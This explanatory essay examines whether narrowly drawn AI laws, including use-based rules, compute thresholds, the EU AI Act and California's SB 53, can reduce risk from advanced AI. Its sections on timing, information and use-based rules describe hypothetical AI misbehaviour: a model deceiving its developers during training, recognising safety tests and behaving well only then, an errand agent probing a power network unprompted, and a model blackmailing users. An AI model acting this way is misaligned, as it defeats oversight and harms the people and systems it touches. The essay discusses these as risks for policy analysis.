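# Whether Narrow AI Regulation Can Be Effective Against Advanced AI

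## What narrow regulation means and how the argument against it runs

Narrow AI regulation is law that deliberately limits which AI it covers and what it requires. Some of these laws apply only to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Others apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, or only to developers above a certain size. Most require disclosure, testing or accident reports, and let companies decide whether to build a system. Critics argue that such rules would do little against artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

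"Regulation" here means binding law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett includes any binding legal rule, from a legislature or an agency, that aims to steer behaviour towards a public policy goal. This definition excludes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the lawyer Jonathan Tam lists among the voluntary safeguards that the US administration prefers.

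### Two meanings of "narrow AI regulation"

"Narrow AI regulation" can mean regulation of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small set of tasks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives processing insurance claims, classifying images and recognising faces as examples. A law about software that scores loan applications regulates narrow AI. Such a law does not control AGI, almost by definition, and nobody wrote it to do so.

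"Narrow AI regulation" can also mean narrowly drawn regulation of any AI, including the most capable. Such a law is limited to certain uses, technical properties or duties. Its opposite is a general power to permit or stop development, such as a licensing regime that requires a public authority's approval before anyone trains a very large model. The serious dispute is about narrowly drawn rules, because legislators have offered several as an answer to catastrophic risk.

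Real bills can be narrow in both ways at once. Texas's HB 1709, which the legislature considered until March 2025, dealt with decisions in banking, insurance, hiring and similar fields where narrow AI is typically used. But its definition of AI also covered general-purpose models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who drafted a job description with a chatbot might have had to give the state an impact assessment. A bill can therefore cover a very general system without addressing the dangers specific to it.

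### AGI and the frontier

How AGI is defined affects the argument against narrow regulation. Schuett uses the term for systems that match or exceed human performance in a wide range of cognitive tasks. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most or all tasks. Because OpenAI's definition includes autonomy, a system that answered expert questions in every field but never acted unprompted would be AGI for Schuett but arguably not for OpenAI. Some objections to narrow rules assume only that a system is general. For example, a law that lists uses is hard to apply to a system that has no particular use. The objection that punishment cannot deter an AGI assumes that the system has goals of its own.

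Neither wording gives a court much to measure. Schuett sets out tests that a legal definition should pass, and doubts that any definition of general intelligence would pass them. Lawmakers have mostly targeted frontier models instead. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. This standard is relative, so a model drops out of the category as stronger ones appear. The first AGI would presumably fall within the category from the start.

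### Triggers and duties

Any such rule has a trigger, which determines whether it applies, and a duty, which is what it requires. One example is Utah's HB 286, a bill that died in the state senate in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those conditions were the trigger, and the duties were to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days.

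The two parts can fail separately. If Utah had lowered the threshold tenfold, the bill would have covered more models without adding any requirements. If the state had added a power to halt training, the bill would have put a heavier burden on the same companies without covering any new ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan sort triggers by what they look at:

- A use-based trigger looks at what someone does with the system, as HB 1709 did with hiring and lending.
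- A model-based trigger looks at a property of the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing cost.
- An entity-based trigger looks at the company. Their own sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of broadly capable models.

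A bill can combine them, as Utah's did with computation and revenue. Commentators disagree about which to prefer. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target use cases and impact, and rely on technical proxies sparingly. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some use-based law but think it is a poor first choice for frontier models, because a model's tendency to deceive would form during training, and its users could do little about it.

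### The laws in question

Four laws supply most of the test cases. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, as *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) summarises. It also requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the authorities, as Tam outlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

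The three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around that core. The core partly reflects the defeat of SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general seek damages from developers whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or comparable losses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over that bill. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

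### Three meanings of "effective"

People who call such a law effective or ineffective may be judging whether it covers the system in question, whether it changes what the developer does, or whether it lowers the risk of severe harm. A law can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a law requires a company to publish a safety framework that it has already published voluntarily. The law covers the company but changes little, except that the company can no longer quietly withdraw the framework. If the law instead makes a careless company write a framework and follow it, the company's conduct changes. But if the framework rests on a mistaken idea of how the model behaves, the danger may be as large as before.

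Schuett defines a regulation's effectiveness as the degree to which it achieves, or progresses towards, its objectives. By that definition, a law is judged against its own stated aims, and California's SB 53 has ambitious ones. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and specifically mentions a model evading its developer's control. So it is fair to ask whether the law lowers the risk of severe harm, as well as whether companies comply.

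His definition also makes effectiveness a matter of degree. A law that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be slightly effective, though most people would still call it inadequate. Evidence that narrow rules do far too little therefore does not show that they do nothing.

### Six steps from a statute to less danger

Suppose a company subject to a disclosure law like California's is training a model that will turn out to act against its developers' wishes. Six things have to go right for the law to prevent the model from causing harm.

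The law's trigger has to cover the model or company in question. The law also has to apply early enough. A duty that starts on the day of sale comes too late if the danger begins when engineers give the model access to the company's own servers. The law has to make the company find out what the model is like and report it truthfully. Someone must be required to act on that information and have enough power over the model to do so. The sanction has to matter to whoever it threatens. And the law has to reach every developer able to build such a system, or a rival elsewhere may build it anyway.

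A six-step argument like this is weak even when each step looks sound. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% a step, it is 53%. To get an 80% chance overall, each step would need to hold about 96% of the time. These percentages are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

Real steps are not independent, so the calculation should use the chance that each step holds given that the earlier ones did. If each step taken alone has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always fail together. It is zero if the failures are spread out so that at least one step fails every time, which is possible because six failure rates of 20% add up to more than 100%.

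Some dependence helps the case for narrow rules, because an authority with good technical staff is more likely both to notice a false report and to know what to do about a true one. Dependence can also weaken the case. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them, so a sharper trigger would produce worse information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a similar circular problem, in which oversight of systems that a company uses only in-house requires information that only oversight could compel.

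The single-chain model also somewhat understates how effective narrow rules can be. A published safety framework may change a company's conduct because customers, journalists or employees hold the company to it, with no official involved. A country can also pass several rules, and if three independent rules each had a 26% chance of working, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one works. But laws that copy one another's triggers and duties tend to fail on the same occasions, and the three state laws are very similar.

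### The argument in numbered form

With one premise for each step and one for everything the steps leave out, the case against narrow regulation runs as follows.

1. Narrow rules fail to cover some of the systems that matter, or will come to miss them as methods of building AI change.
2. Where they do apply, they apply after the danger has begun.
3. They do not give the authorities true information about what the systems can and will do.
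4. They oblige nobody to act on the information they do produce.
5. Their penalties do not deter the companies, or the AI systems, whose conduct creates the danger.
6. They leave some capable developers out of reach.
7. They bring no useful indirect effects, such as preparing the way for stronger rules.

Therefore narrow regulation does not substantially lower the risk of severe harm from AGI.

A critic does not need all of the first six premises, because a rule that fails completely at any one step has no direct effect. But the conclusion is about narrow rules in general, so a defender needs only one rule, or one combination of rules, that gets through every step. The critic needs premise 7 either way, since a law that prevents nothing by itself may still produce evidence and experienced officials for the next law.

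No single author states this argument whole. Its parts come from people with different aims, and several of them want more regulation.

On the premise about coverage, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lists of uses and computing thresholds both miss frontier risks. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance* describes how legal proxies such as "frontier AI" can drift from a rule's purpose, which it calls the "governance misspecification problem". Kwon and Casper make most of the argument about timing and much of the argument about information. California and New York explicitly address in-house use, which Kwon and Casper do not dispute, but neither state defines key terms such as "extensively" or has an independent way to verify what companies report. The computer scientist Michael Cohen and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system could recognise a safety test and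 behave well during it.

Premise 4 is based more on the state of American law than on any one critic. Tam notes that bills in Congress would create mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but that none has passed.

The premise about penalties rests on two separate arguments, one about companies and one about AI systems. *Why I am skeptical of AI regulation as an x risk mitigation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, says that large companies often break rules and carry on, sometimes because the conduct earns more than the fine costs. The post gives no examples, and it names export controls as regulation that does work. One commenter drew the milder conclusion that regulation "needs teeth". Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with those of humans, already expects people to switch it off, so a threat of punishment adds no deterrent. They call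 laws against human misuse of AI welcome but insufficient.

*AI regulation may be more important than AI* holds that people are safe only if nobody, ever, can build a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Its author concludes that regulation must have global reach, rather than that it is futile. The strength of premise 6 depends on how much such a system costs to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its systems. Regulators can find that many firms, but they would have far more trouble finding thousands.

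Premise 7 has the least support, and defenders of the existing laws dispute it most strongly. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, finds it puzzling that writers who expect AI disasters and agree that targeted laws are needed oppose such laws whenever a legislature considers one.

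## Rules that apply to particular uses of AI

In a use-based rule, legislators list the uses of AI that they consider dangerous or unfair, such as deciding who gets a loan, and impose duties on whoever builds or operates a system for one of these purposes.

### The European lists and the Texas bill

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. The practices banned by Article 5 include social scoring, manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. High-risk uses remain legal but carry duties. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and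 elections. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

Companies that supply a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data they trained it on, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can supervise it. The organisation using it must appoint a competent person to supervise it. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review, which reported the new dates in July 2026, adds that the Omnibus bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

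Texas's HB 1709 set a much lower threshold. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the bill, developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, would have had to write a risk management plan and an "algorithmic impact assessment" for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs, or the terms on offer. A "decision" included small steps towards the final choice. When an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm decides who sees the advert, so posting it might have required an assessment. The employer in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which the bill would apparently have exempted, but a large company would have faced the same problem. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

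Rules of this kind developed around software built for one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that programs for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so the same rules on fairness and explanation can apply to all of them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code, and each use raises different concerns. Legislators sometimes miss this difference. New Mexico's HB 60 covered systems that generate content, yet it required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement suits a loan-scoring program, which has identifiable factors such as income and past defaults, but a chatbot trained on text from across the internet has no such list to disclose.

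### Uses, methods and capabilities as triggers

Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should cover all the cases that need regulation and no others. It should be precise and understandable to people without expert knowledge. It should also be easy to apply using information that is typically available, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

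The term "AI" fails several of these tests. For example, it covers chess programs, which don't need regulation. Schuett therefore compares three alternatives: a system's technical approach, application, and capabilities. He calls his ratings subjective.

| Requirement | Technical approach (e.g. reinforcement learning) | Application (e.g. facial recognition) | Capability (e.g. moving physical objects) |
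|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids covering too much | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids covering too little | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Only rules triggered by an AI system's application avoid covering too much, because lawmakers are often worried about the application itself. Capabilities are less precise triggers, since industrial robots and vending machines can both move objects but pose very different risks. Because no single trigger covers everything it should, Schuett recommends combining them. For instance, a law might cover facial recognition for policing only where developers built the system with supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples.

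For AGI, he doubts that a list of applications would be much use, because generality defines such a system. He suggests that lawmakers could still distinguish broad types, such as systems that answer questions and systems that carry out commands. But he expects the emphasis to shift towards capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance.

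Schuett spends only a few sentences on this, but the table supports him. In it, applications already get a doubtful mark for flexibility because new ones keep appearing. With a task-specific system, a new application usually means a new product, which gives legislators some time to notice it. With a general model, anyone can create a new use immediately by typing a new instruction. Jeremie Harris made a similar point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can count all the uses of ChatGPT and compared regulating them one by one to a losing game of whac-a-mole, though he limited the claim to the more extreme risks.

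### One model in four jobs

Suppose a company trains one general model. An employer uses it to screen job applicants, a shop uses it to chat with customers, and a member of the public uses it as an agent to run errands online. The company also uses it to design and test its next model. The table shows the duties each use would create.

| What the model does | EU AI Act, rules on uses | HB 1709, planning duties as proposed |
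|---|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | High-risk from 2 December 2027: risk management, data checks, documentation, human supervision | Risk management plan and impact assessment |
| Chats with consumers | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI; the ban on harmful manipulation applies | None, unless the chat affects access to something like insurance, or its terms |
| Acts as an agent online | Depends on the errand; booking a flight is on neither list | Depends on the errand |
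| Does AI research inside its developer | None | None |

The hiring case has the heaviest duties, but they may fall on the wrong company. Wang and colleagues note that under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs could therefore become responsible for training data it has never seen, and would need the developer's help to comply.

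The agent is harder to classify because the Act sorts systems mainly by intended purpose. Suppose a householder asks the agent to compare electricity tariffs, and it starts probing the power company's network for a way in. The high-risk list covers AI that helps to run critical infrastructure. Nobody intended this agent for that purpose, so its behaviour would not make it high-risk. Computer crime law might apply if prosecutors could identify someone who intended the probing.

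Neither law covers the research case. No consumer is affected, AI research is not among the eight areas, and the Act exempts research, testing and development activity before a system reaches the market or enters service. Yet Schuett's example of a worrying capability, repeated self-improvement, would be most likely to appear in research. The Act has other duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but these depend on the model's properties rather than its use.

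So these laws impose the heaviest duties on systems with narrow, familiar jobs and the lightest on systems with the most freedom. That is reasonable for laws meant to prevent discrimination, since an unfair hiring tool harms people today. The imbalance matters only when someone offers the same laws as protection against AGI.

A legislature could close part of the gap by adding AI research to the list of high-risk uses. Use-based law allows this, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that use-based law could apply to a developer that used its own model to trade on financial markets. But a duty attached to a use begins only when the use does, after the developer has trained the model.

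### What a user can do about misalignment

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect misalignment to arise in training, before any customer uses the model. A hospital or bank that bought access would see only the model's answers to its own requests. It could not examine how the developer trained the model, and would seldom have the expertise to recognise a hidden tendency, let alone remove one. The user might also be the victim, and it makes little sense to give people the duty of preventing a model from blackmailing them.

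They add two practical complaints. First, use-based law requires legislators to predict the important uses of a technology that may create new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity. Second, it burdens far more people than a law aimed at a few developers, as the job advert in Texas shows. Ball had raised the second complaint earlier in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, where he wrote that rules on "use" sound friendly to business but often end up with a far broader scope.

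The argument about training is strongest against laws that bind only users. The EU Act and HB 1709 also put duties on developers once their product has a regulated use. Users can also restrict a model they cannot correct. The hospital can give the model access only to the records it needs, log what it does and require a doctor's approval before any prescription goes out. These limits help whether the model is malicious, confused or badly instructed. They help much less when the developer uses the model internally, because no outside customer is there to impose them.

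### The case for regulating uses

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) that the law should address how people use AI rather than how developers build it. He observes that no single law governs how engineers build computers, and that American legislators left the basic protocols of the internet and email alone but punished people who used these technologies to break the law. Similarly, a person who attacks someone with a hammer is guilty of assault, but no separate law governs how manufacturers make hammers. Fraud, civil rights and consumer protection laws contain no exception for AI, and Perault would fund training for prosecutors to enforce them. He warns that rules on model development would favour large companies with dozens of lawyers over startups.

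This works well for crimes that people commit with AI. But the hammer comparison only fits when a person wields the tool. If an agent does something harmful that neither its user nor its developer asked for, there is no obvious culprit of the kind Perault describes. A court may still find someone negligent, but it would have to decide how carefully the developer should have built the system, which is the question Perault wants to keep out of regulation.

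In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a more technical version of the case, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. According to the summary in AI-Radar's *Regolamentare l'uso dell'AI, non i modelli sottostanti*, it argues that anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licences and limits on publishing models would restrain only honest companies. It proposes that the law instead sort deployments by risk and impose more duties on the riskier ones. The point about copying is persuasive for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make the model work, but less so for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can still change it or switch it off.

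Rules on uses and outcomes also tend to last longer. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still protects patient data from new AI tools. Wang and colleagues describe how EU law on genetically modified crops singled out one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained similar crops with comparable or possibly greater risks. A rule about the finished crop would have been harder to avoid.

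An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can certify a general system in advance for every task, tool and setting, since some of the tools do not exist yet. It proposes regulating consequential activities, such as driving or practising medicine, much as the law does for people, and continuing to evaluate the systems while they are in use. Regulators would then not have to list every possible use. However, the rules would apply only when a system is doing a recognised activity, and the agent probing the power network was not.

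Wang and colleagues would nevertheless allow rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: regulating uses is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the harms. They discuss catastrophic harm, including loss of control over advanced AI, as a case where it could be too late to regulate once the harm appears. Their general preference for use-based rules therefore does not support relying on such rules against AGI.

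### Mueller's objection to the idea of AGI

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues that no exception is needed because the danger is imaginary. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises three fallacies he finds in predictions of AI catastrophe: that a machine could have human-like general intelligence, that machines would have human-like goals and a desire to survive, and that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. In the abstract of his 2024 paper, reproduced on mafr.fr (2024), he says that the myth pushes governments towards precautionary rules on the design of all AI and distracts them from realistic risks posed by particular uses and users.

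Mueller is right that "AGI" is a poor legal term, and Schuett agrees, but the objection to use-based rules does not depend on the term. It applies to any model that can do many different tasks and sometimes acts against its instructions. Such a model does not need human-like desires to mislead its operator. It does not need unlimited power to cause a disaster either, since ordinary computer worms have caused billions of dollars in damage.

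### Slow adoption as a safeguard

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed argument for focusing on uses. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, it predicts that AI will matter as much as electricity did and spread about as gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a method, building products and getting organisations to adopt them as separate stages. In their view, capabilities can jump at the first stage, but benefits and harms come mainly at the last, which takes decades.

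Their evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organisations use statistics to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. A sepsis warning tool from the medical software company Epic shows why hospitals are cautious. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. AI use was also limited in ordinary work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

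Regulation is one reason risky fields adopt AI slowly, and regulators sometimes have real power to enforce it. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. After the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the driverless car company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. A use-based rule can therefore stop a company if it lets an authority withdraw permission. They admit that regulation worked less well for social media, because it was hard to prove which harms the recommendation algorithms had caused, and regulators were slow.

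They think the same gradual process would catch misaligned systems. If a robot ignored traffic laws to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, for example, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important, because organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has done well at smaller ones. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero, and favour defences around the system, such as monitoring and better computer security.

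Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate attackers, who can do harm without an organisation changing its habits. To counter such attacks, they rely on resilience, such as helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their own security flaws. Slow adoption also offers no protection against an AI agent that attacks a computer system unprompted, since the victim need not have adopted AI.

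### The assumption in dispute

Defenders of use-based rules assume that an AI system must get past human gatekeepers before it can do great harm, and that these gatekeepers will notice its faults while the stakes are still low. If so, rules for AI in hospitals, in banks and on roads apply at the right time, and it hardly matters that misalignment began in training. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends this claim even to AI that improves itself, arguing that the risks would still arise when people deploy it and that many of the limits on its power would lie outside the system.

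Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model might deceive its developers during training. Such a model could pass the early trials through the same deception that would make it dangerous later. The paperclip robot is easy to catch because it does not hide its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor report that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system from the inside. Whether developers can do that well enough is an open technical question, which cannot be settled by regulating particular uses of AI.

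The assumption can also fail without deception. A hospital may take ten years to let AI prescribe drugs, but the householder's agent gets a web browser on its first day. Its task is trivial, but the browser connects it to many of the same networks that a cautious institution spends years learning to protect. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor document limits which decisions people hand over to AI, but it does much less to limit what a capable agent could reach from an unimportant job, or from inside the company that is still developing it.

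## Compute thresholds as a test of which models are covered

Because no list of uses fits a general model well, the EU and California identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. A compute threshold is easy to write into a statute, but it is harder to tell whether it picks out the models that matter. If it does not, the first premise of the argument against narrow regulation holds for these laws too.

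### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places.

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

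training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) rounds the same calculation to 4 × 10^25.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 40,000 such chips three months.

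### The European and Californian lines

The EU threshold is 10^25 operations used in training, and the Californian threshold is 10^26. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B was well above the EU threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk | The model is a "frontier model" |
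| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a report when releasing the model, report critical safety incidents |
| Further duties for large companies | None | Above $500 million in annual revenue: publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |

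The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave 10^25 as the compute threshold as of 27 July 2026. The amendments that took effect that day delayed the duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out.

A developer can contest the European presumption. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the duties still apply while the Commission considers the case. Promising good safeguards does not help, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold.

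The European Commission also has a lower threshold. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is also only a guide, since a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech exceeds it but is not general-purpose.

California's 10^26 threshold also appeared in SB 1047 and in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research showed models above the threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics expected cheaper computing to push ordinary models above the threshold, so the legislature added the $100 million minimum.

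### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an easy first test to separate the few models worth examining from the many that are not. Closer tests then determine what the developer has to do. EU law already takes this approach to online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, even though reaching that number does not in itself make the platform dangerous.

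Training compute is a suitable test of which models are covered because large training runs require planning and reserved chips, so developers can estimate the total before training starts. The European Commission expects them to make this estimate, and to notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Tests of a model's behaviour cannot be run this early because the model does not exist yet. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the compute figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

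A compute threshold also spares small developers, because training runs large enough to reach it are expensive. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. The threshold is also hard to evade without a loss of performance, since a company that cuts compute to stay below it usually gets a weaker model for a given design and training method.

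Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.9, and the errors at each link were unrelated, compute would correlate with risk at 0.9³, or about 0.73. If each correlation were 0.7, the result would be about 0.34. These correlations are illustrative, but they show why Heim and Koessler would not use compute alone to decide which safeguards a company must adopt.

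### Models that think for longer

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan report disagreement over whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but they think the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

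Models like o1-mini do better on many tasks when given more time to reason, so their ability depends partly on inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. Other leading developers soon copied this method, so a law's failure to cover o1-mini matters even though nobody showed that the model could cause a catastrophe.

Adding inference compute to the training total would not solve the problem. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so a million tokens of reasoning would take about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a forty-millionth of the model's training compute. That reasoning might determine whether the model can complete a hard task, but it would not noticeably change the total.

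A separate limit on inference compute would be hard to define. Osogami points out that researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and that the effect varies with the task and the model. An agent may also save the results of one session for another agent to use later, so it is unclear where a single run ends. Some agents may keep learning while they work, so the same operations would count as both training and inference.

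### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a model on a large collection of text and then refine it. Much of the refinement now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving refinement out of the compute count because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10% to 20% of total training compute, with many observers expecting the share to grow.

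Both laws count reinforcement learning, which was the better choice. But they count each operation equally, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more ability than one spent on pretraining. The research institute Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. For GPT-5, OpenAI had put more of its effort into refining a smaller model. A compute threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker one.

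OpenAI publishes neither figure, so the comparison is an estimate. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the ranking by compute may have been wrong only temporarily, but a fixed threshold cannot adjust for such a period.

The gap is wider when another company refines the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company could use a tenth of that on reinforcement learning, make the model considerably better at hacking, and still not count as its provider.

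### Small models taught by large ones

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The European guidelines leave the compute used to train the large model out of the small model's total, but they count the compute the large model uses to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away.

Suppose a small model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher model with a trillion parameters generates a tenth of those tokens, that adds about 2 × 10^24 operations. The total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. If the teacher generates all 10 trillion tokens, the total is about 2.2 × 10^25 and the small model is covered.

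The count thus includes heavy use of a teacher but not lighter use. It also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. If the teacher's owner in the second case had published the data first, the small model's count would fall back to 1.8 × 10^24. California's definition mentions later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data.

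### Systems of many models

Both laws measure each model separately, although many AI products combine several models with other software. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each would stay below the European threshold even if they worked together. The guidelines add up the compute when a developer merges several models' parameters into one model, but they count models separately if the models only exchange messages.

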